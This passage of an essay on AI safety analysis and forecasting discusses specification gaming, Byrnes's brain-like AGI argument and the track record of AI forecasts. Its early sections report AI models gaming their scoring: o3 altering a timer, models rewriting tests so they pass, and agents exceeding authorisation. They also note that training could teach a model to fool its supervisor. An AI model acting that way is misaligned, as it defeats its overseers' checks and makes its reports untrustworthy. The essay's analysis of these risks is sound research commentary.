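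Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected advanced AI to understand what people wanted but not care. Bostrom had likewise written in 2014 that a machine might know what its programmers had meant and still pursue the goal they had actually given it. Barnett answered that developers had access to GPT-4's understanding. They could ask it to judge an outcome and use the answer in another program, which he argued gave them the kind of usable description of human values that MIRI had said would be hard to write.

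Barnett's answer is good, but it leaves open whether such a judge would stay accurate when another system was optimizing hard for a high mark from it. Byrnes points out that if developers train an LLM too strongly against a network that predicts human approval, the LLM learns to produce strange outputs that the network wrongly rates highly. Developers therefore limit how far this training can change the model.

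Understanding people is also useful for deceiving them. *Success without dignity*, an essay about how AI development might go well without extraordinary effort, suggests that training on large amounts of text could give an AI both the concept of doing what its supervisor hopes for and the concept of fooling the supervisor into thinking it did well. The essay adds that basic checks might make such deception hard to carry out. Which of the two a model pursues depends on what developers reward after this training, and GPT-4's good judgement in conversation is not much evidence either way.

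### The return of exploited scores

Before ChatGPT, AI safety researchers often discussed specification gaming, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not want. A Tetris-playing program paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. An agent in a boat-racing game kept circling and hitting the same targets because this scored more than finishing the race. Byrnes recalls that after ChatGPT, worrying about this problem became "almost a joke". In June 2025, he predicted that it would return in full with the next technique, because programmers would again write the score in code.

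Part of the earlier analysis became relevant again with reasoning models, which are still LLMs. If the program that marks their answers checks only whether code passes some tests, a model can get full marks by changing the tests so they always pass. Byrnes notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI had admitted to training models with faulty marking programs that rewarded cheating.

METR gave an especially clear example that June. It had asked o3 to make a program run faster, and in some attempts o3 altered the timer instead. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user would have wanted this, the answer was no every time. Barnett was therefore right that LLMs can identify what people want, but, as his critics argued, this does not guarantee that LLMs will do it. During 2026, AI companies and outside testers reported further cases of agents exploiting how their work was scored or going beyond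 what anyone had authorised.

These reports are better evidence for the relation between training and behaviour than for the older scenarios. Specification gaming shows that training on a faulty score can teach a system to exploit the score. But most agents still do roughly what most users ask, and they rarely fail by taking a sentence too literally. A model that changes a timer doesn't necessarily have a long-term goal. Bostrom's argument about acquiring resources also requires a system that makes long plans and has preferences about how they turn out, and cheating on short tasks is much weaker evidence of that.

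### Byrnes's "Foom and Doom"

In *Foom & Doom 2*, the second of two essays, Byrnes predicts a change of technique much larger than the one that brought transformers. He expects it to lead to what he calls brain-like AGI, and he thinks most safety research on LLMs will be of little help with that kind of AI. "Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise to superintelligence, and "doom" for a catastrophe that follows.

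His main reason is that the two kinds of system would get their abilities from different places. LLMs get theirs mostly by imitating human text. He illustrates this with some admittedly invented figures for the chance that a model produces a correct proof of a difficult theorem:

- 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training
- 0.1% after training on text
- 1% after training on human or AI feedback
- 30% after reinforcement learning with checkable answers

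The rise from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 30% is about 49.5 factors of ten, and training on text supplies 47 of them, or 95%. Byrnes puts the share of LLMs' competent behaviour that comes from imitation even higher, at 99%. Reinforcement learning supplies only the remaining 2.5 factors of ten, but a user would notice that step most, since it turns a model that nearly always fails into one that succeeds nearly a third of the time. The figures help explain where an LLM's range of possible behaviour comes from, but are less useful for judging which behaviour reinforcement learning will bring out.

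Byrnes thinks imitation matters for safety because people who act kindly are usually not pretending, so a model that copies them usually isn't either. A brain-like AGI would instead learn what to want from a score, as he thinks people do from built-in rewards such as food and company. Watching people would teach it facts about them but would not make it want to be like them. He compares this to seeing a man queue for ice cream, which shows an observer where to get ice cream but gives them no reason to join the queue unless they already want some.

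Several methods that work on LLMs would then fail. Training on human feedback works partly because it changes the model only slightly, but a brain-like AGI would have to learn all its behaviour from its score. Using a weaker, trusted AI to check a stronger one would also become harder. If the stronger AI has spent six months planning a new company, a checker that looks at one decision in a thousand would lack the background to judge it, and getting that background could mean redoing most of the work.

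Researchers commonly worry that an LLM will learn a goal that matches its score during training but departs from it in new situations after release. That worry would shrink, however, for a system that never stopped learning, because it would receive a new score for whatever it did and could learn from its mistakes. Byrnes thinks the worry would remain mainly for actions the system took that nobody could undo, such as copying itself elsewhere, and for experiences it deliberately avoided.

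Ryan Greenblatt, who had raised GPT-4o's ARC-AGI score, replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 2* that many safety methods should carry over, including training on human feedback, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) and control (measures that prevent an AI from doing harm even if it tries to). He also expected developers to keep LLMs and combine them with any new technique. He and Byrnes disagree, too, about the earlier move to LLMs from systems like DeepMind's MuZero, which in 2019 learned to play board games and Atari games by reinforcement learning, without being given the rules. Greenblatt thinks the move caused no great break in measured progress, and Byrnes thinks the two kinds of system are wildly different for safety. Both could be right, because measured progress can follow the same trend across systems that fail in different ways.

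According to Byrnes, Christiano wrote in 2023 that more than ten years had brought "essentially no changes to the basic paradigm that would be relevant to alignment", the task of making an AI want what its developers intend. The history of training on human feedback supports Christiano's view, but the temporary decline of interest in specification gaming supports Byrnes's.

The case for working on today's systems depends more on how much safety work would carry over to a new technique than on how likely a new technique is. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the first very powerful AI will use a new technique. If 80% of current safety work would carry over to it, the expected share that remains useful is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%. If only 10% would carry over, the share is 37%. Raising the chance of a new technique to 90% lowers these shares to 82% and 19%. These figures are invented, and they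 treat all safety work as equally likely to carry over, which is too simple. Control depends mostly on who runs the computers and what the AI can access, so it is more likely to carry over than a method that relies on the AI imitating human text.

The pessimistic induction can also be applied to Byrnes's argument. Human brains give him a reason for his picture of the next technique, because they show that some such system is possible. But people can build aircraft without copying birds, and if the next technique learns in some other way, much of his detailed analysis will not apply to it either.

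### What each analysis assumed

These cases suggest sorting analysis by what it assumes about AI systems, and checking how long each assumption has held.

| Assumption | Game-playing agents of the late 2010s | Chat models, 2022–2024 | Reasoning models and agents since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system has one intended purpose | Yes | No | No |
| Ability depends mainly on computation during training | Partly, as search during play also helped | Yes | Partly |
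| Ability comes mainly from training to raise a score | Yes | No | Partly |
| People can easily tell which of two outputs is better | Usually | Usually | Less often, on long jobs |
| The system stops learning when it goes into use | Yes | Yes | Usually |

Analysis of specification gaming (third row) looked obsolete in 2023 and relevant again in 2025 because developers had moved to a technique that relied less on scores, then started using scores heavily again. The relation between scores and behaviour had not changed. Symbolic AI has also partly returned, since researchers now check LLMs' proofs with Lean. An analysis that no longer describes the leading systems may therefore still be worth keeping, with a note of the conditions under which it would apply.

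The second row shows that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations came from an unusual period. AlphaGo had already gained a great deal of strength by searching during play, so someone drafting the Act in 2023 could have found a seven-year-old example of computation at the time of use. Looking at earlier waves is an easy way to find assumptions that hold only in the current one.

This check cannot expose an assumption that has held in every wave so far, such as the one in the last row. Safety tests before release and many of the EU's rules for general-purpose models depend on that assumption. If a system's weights kept changing for as long as people used it, a company that tested it in March might have to test it again in June. Regulators would also have to decide when to stop counting the computation used to train it.

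## What forecasters' results show and how to allow for the next wave

Readers can check a forecast that gives a number and a date even if its author never stated the assumptions behind it. Since 2021 several groups have collected such forecasts about AI and compared them with the results. Most were too low, some were about right, and one of the best known was too high.

### Two contests from before ChatGPT

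In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, had the forecasting platform Hypermind run a contest on four benchmarks. Two were for LLMs. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects. Between 60 and 70 people gave probabilities for the best score any system would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years.

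Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the first results. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters' central estimates were 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, nearly what they had expected for June 2025. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. They did better on the two vision benchmarks, though they slightly overestimated progress on one, which tests whether a program still recognises pictures altered to fool it.

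Nearly all the gain on MATH came on the last day, when Google published the results of its model Minerva. If Google had waited until July, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too high. The prizes were also small, averaging about $80 per person for each benchmark. But bad luck and weak incentives do not fully explain the low forecast. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a one in four chance that it would be above 50.3% even then.

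Google built Minerva by combining familiar ideas. It took an existing LLM, trained it further on mathematical text, had it write out its working, and chose the most common answer from many attempts. Forecasters therefore made one of their largest errors about a model that used no new technique.

People who had seen Minerva predicted the following year's results well. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt scored predictions for June 2023 that he and users of the forecasting website Metaculus had made in July 2022. The actual results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, and the Metaculus forecast was slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters were again much too low on MMLU.

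In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments. The 169 participants made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI results.

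| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four occurring. But anyone who underestimated LLMs in general would have been too low on every row, so the table is better evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones. The participants were too optimistic about clean energy, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

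Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat extending the trend. These results somewhat support extrapolation, although the institute points out that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple rules.

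### Forecasts made after reasoning models appeared

A survey on AI progress in 2025 drew 421 forecasters, many of them early in AI careers. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of tasks from cybersecurity competitions.

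They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. So even people who expected very rapid progress in AI could underestimate its sales and overestimate public worry about it.

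The good FrontierMath forecast owed a lot to its timing. OpenAI's o3 had just raised the best score from 2% to 24%, so anyone who took that result into account only had to predict what would happen after the jump. Forecasting a month earlier would have been much harder.

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and superforecasters every month, along with members of the public, to track how their views change (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In late 2025 the panel predicted AI scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

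The experts' forecasts were too low, but this result does not show that progress was five years ahead of schedule. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. With so few problems, the standard error of a 33% score is about 12 points.

In April and May 2026 the panel predicted the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year, measured at a success rate of 80% instead of the usual 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

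The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours only in 2030, which implies a sharp slowdown after 2026. The experts forecast a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and it would need to double about one and a quarter times to reach eight hours. Even if it doubled only every 196.5 days, the slowest of the three rates METR has published for its 50% horizon, it would reach eight hours by September 2027. The experts may be right, but several earlier groups underestimated progress.

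*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake. This scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, developments predicted for two years after the scenario's start would take about three. Forecasters grading their own work is usually a reason for suspicion, but here the result was unfavorable to them.

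Part of the shortfall may come from a starting estimate that was too high. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said it had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. It had made the estimate before METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Progress measured from too high a starting value looks slower than it was.

### Dates for human-level AI

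Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to score because the event has not happened, but readers can see how the dates change. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 50% chance that unaided machines will outperform people at every task by 2047. In the group's survey a year earlier, that date was 2060. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, but neither was a change of technique.

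The answers also depend on the wording. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and the date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than for every task, although an occupation consists of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), suggests that the later date includes the time businesses would take to put the machines to use. But AI Impacts asked when occupations would become *automatable*, which does not require any business to automate them. Such a large gap between similar questions suggests that many researchers did not have a settled view on either.

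Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts on the website Metaculus went from putting general AI about fifty years away to about five. But the median date for the site's more demanding definition of general AI moved a year or two later during 2025, while reasoning models and agents were spreading rapidly.

Sarma and colleagues think the general shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power all show it. But these methods are less independent than they look, because the people behind all of them were watching the same LLMs improve. At least one participant in the 2022 tournament had also cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating AI. If LLMs stalled, forecasts from all three methods would probably shift to later dates together.

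### Whether errors grew when techniques changed

The scored forecasts do not clearly show that forecasters do worst when a new technique arrives between the forecast and the result. We would expect that pattern if new techniques were the reason AI is hard to predict.

| Forecast | New kind of training in between? | Error |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, from 2021 to 2022 | No | Much too low |
| MATH and MMLU, from 2022 to 2023, by Steinhardt and Metaculus | No | Small |
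| Olympiad gold, from 2022 to 2025 | Yes, reasoning training | Much too low |
| Benchmarks for 2025 | No, forecasters knew about reasoning models | Mostly small |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, from 2025 to 2026 | No | Too low |
| *AI 2027*, during 2025 | No | Too high |

Reasoning training may well have contributed to the Olympiad error, but the MATH error was about as bad without it. A low starting point seems to have mattered more. AI systems scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest began, were far from an Olympiad gold medal in 2022, and had solved at most one in fifteen of the LiveCodeBench problems. Forecasters did better where scores had already begun to climb, which fits Erdil's argument that extrapolation works poorly for tasks AI can barely do. Cybench is an exception, since forecasters did poorly on it even though systems already scored 35%, and six cases are too few to establish the pattern.

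All these forecasts were about the LLM era, so they don't show how forecasters would cope with a change as large as the one in 2012. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that the field has too few settled forecasts to judge whether people who say "70%" about advanced AI are right 70% of the time.

### AI models as forecasters of science

AI systems might eventually predict new techniques better than people can. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six LLMs on questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They asked each model whether an advance would happen by a given date, which of four methods would achieve it, how the model would solve the problem, and when the result would appear. The main results cover advances that became public after each model's training data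 ended.

GPT-5.4 picked the right method 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49% of the time, and no model exceeded 53%. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. When the models had to propose a method themselves, their proposals were not much like the method that had worked, and the best score, GPT-5.4's, was 3.3 out of 10.

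The multiple-choice score is therefore a poor guide to whether an LLM could predict the next AI technique. Each question lists four options, including one that works, but a forecaster in 2016 had no list that included the transformer. The yes-or-no questions may slightly understate a model's forecasting ability, because Wu and colleagues made the false ones by altering details of real findings. A model could correctly predict where a field was heading and still miss the altered detail.

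All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, by about 5 months for the best and 36 for the worst. For example, GPT-5.4 expected a particular finding about opioid painkillers in November 2029, but researchers published it in December 2025. Some of this lateness arises because Wu and colleagues included only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 projects an average finishing date of 2028. Some will finish early and some late, but a test in early 2026 can include only those already finished, so the forecaster's dates will look too late on every question.

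LLMs do much better at forecasting ordinary events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them with people on a benchmark that includes many questions about quantities with long records, such as prices. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of comparisons by Metaculus, still puts the best human forecasters ahead. Either way, a model that is good at predicting next month's prices may still be unable to predict discoveries.

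### Dividing a forecast into two parts

A forecast about AI in five years combines two judgements that people seldom separate: how far the current technique will go, and whether something will replace it. Let *C* be the chance that the current technique reaches some stated goal within five years. Let *N* be the chance that a new technique appears in that time, and *S* the chance that the new technique then reaches the goal before the five years are over. The chance of reaching the goal is

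*P* = *C* + (1 − *C*) × *N* × *S*.

Suppose a forecaster gives the current technique a 20% chance. Lindy's law gives a 36% chance of another advance as large as the transformer within five years, and the forecaster guesses that such an advance would be enough half the time. Then

*P* = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 34%.

Someone who considered only the current technique would say 20%. Someone convinced that LLMs can never reach the goal would set *C* to zero and still get 0.36 × 0.5 = 18%.

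The next table halves and doubles each input while keeping the other two fixed.

| Input | If halved | If doubled |
|---|---|---|
| *C*, current technique succeeds (20%) | 26% | 51% |
| *N*, new technique appears (36%) | 27% | 49% |
| *S*, new technique is enough (50%) | 27% | 49% |

*S* is probably the least reliable input, because it describes a technique nobody has seen. It also has to allow for development time. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, so a technique that appears in year four may be too late. If the new technique needed two years of development, it would have to appear within three years. Lindy's law gives that a 25% chance, which lowers the forecast to 30%.

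The calculation assumes independence: *N* and *S* are the same whether or not the current technique succeeds. That assumption could make the total too high or too low. If LLMs disappointed investors, research money might disappear and *N* might fall to 20%, for a total of 28%. If researchers switched to other ideas instead, *N* might rise to 50%, for a total of 40%. And if LLMs failed because the goal was unusually hard, a new technique would be more likely to fail too. Estimating *N* and *S* for a world in which the current technique has failed makes the formula valid without assuming independence.

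### Conditional forecasts, review dates and early signs

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if something else happens. Suppose someone puts the chance that agents can complete month-long software projects by 2030 at 60% if spending on computing keeps growing, and at 25% if that growth stops. A reader who thinks spending has a 70% chance of continuing to grow gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.25, or about 50%. A reader who thinks it has a 30% chance gets about 36%. The conditional forecast lets the two readers see that they disagree only about future spending.

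Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for governments, because officials cannot learn from a single probability whether anything they do would change it. But a conditional forecast can be accurate and still mislead officials about what extra money would achieve. For example, AI might advance faster in years when governments spend more on it simply because an earlier breakthrough led to both the faster progress and the spending. A conditional forecast also cannot be scored if its condition never occurs.

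The expert panel's median date for AGI, defined as AI that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost, is 2050. People can easily miss that this date applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Combining the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the date by which AGI is as likely as not is later than 2050.

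A forecast is easier to correct when its assumptions are written down. In the worked example, a forecaster might write, "I assume that nobody will find a practical way for a deployed LLM to keep learning before the end of 2027." The forecaster should recalculate if someone finds one in 2027, and should review the forecast at the end of the year even if nobody does, because five years without a new technique is different evidence from one year without it. The AI Futures Project could separate a wrong starting value from a wrong growth rate only because it had written both down.

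An annual survey is a simple way to make sure past forecasts get reviewed. The AI Futures Project compared predictions for 2025 with the results, then invited people to register new ones in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) goes further, grading the predictions in a well-known 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027 and stating in advance what evidence would change each verdict. It rates three predictions as on track, four as undecided and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

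Predictions that can be checked early are especially useful for extreme claims. Anthropic has forecast extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts the chance at about 6% in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, but gives Anthropic some credit for making a forecast at all. It wishes Anthropic had also predicted what would happen first, so that people could check progress before 2027.

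Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make people reconsider any forecast of slow progress: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Both would be important, but they would mostly show that capable AI had already arrived. A sign that a new technique was coming might instead be a small system that learned a new field by changing its own weights, even if it scored far below the best LLMs.

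Suppose that such a small success has a 60% chance of being seen if a new technique is coming within five years, and a 20% chance otherwise. Seeing it raises *N* from 36% to

(0.36 × 0.6) / (0.36 × 0.6 + 0.64 × 0.2) ≈ 63%,

and the whole forecast from 34% to 45%. If false alarms were as common as real ones, the sign would change nothing, however exciting the press coverage.

### Wide ranges and when they are empty

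The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini recommends very wide ranges in forecasts. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he would not be surprised if LLMs outperformed experts at most intellectual work within three to five years, or if they improved only in ordinary ways. He thought something in between was more likely than either. He gave his own record as one reason. Until about 2021, he had considered language models amusing toys and thought that training them to predict text would never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs.

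Carlini argues that no known law of physics limits LLMs in the way that one limits a hot-air balloon, and that people who name something LLMs will never do have often had to revise the claim. But he also argues that progress has depended on rapidly growing spending, as the American space programme's did in the 1960s. NASA's share of the federal budget rose about fortyfold in seven years and then halved within five, and when Carlini wrote, nobody had walked on the moon for more than fifty years.

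No result can prove a range this wide wrong, because it allows for both a revolution and a plateau, but a good scoring rule still penalises needless vagueness. It also penalises a narrow range that is wrong too often. Suppose one forecaster spreads probability evenly over every benchmark score from 0 to 100. Another puts 90% of it between 60 and 80 and spreads the rest evenly over the other scores. One common rule scores each forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual result. Under this rule, the second forecaster does better on average if the result falls between 60 and 80 more than 58% of the time.

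One way to test whether a forecast range is empty is to ask its author what result, within a year or two, would make them change it. Carlini partly passes this test. He wrote that he would become much more sceptical of rapid growth if nobody showed within two years how to train new models on the output of current ones, but he admitted that DeepSeek's R1 had arguably done this already, which makes the condition weak. He gave better signs of a plateau: more expensive models that barely improved on their predecessors, and investors losing interest. He also offered to write a paper with any sceptic who could list simple tasks that no model would soon solve, and gave the models a 70% chance of winning. This forecast is much narrower than his headline range, and a sceptic could prove it wrong.

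Sarma and colleagues argue that planners can use forecasts without agreeing on exact probabilities, as military planners prepare for wars they consider unlikely. But preparation costs money, so planners still need to know roughly how likely each future is. A $10 million precaution that would prevent a $100 million loss is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 10%. A forecast of 15% to 60% is enough to justify the precaution because the whole range is above 10%, while a much narrower forecast of 5% to 15% leaves the decision open.
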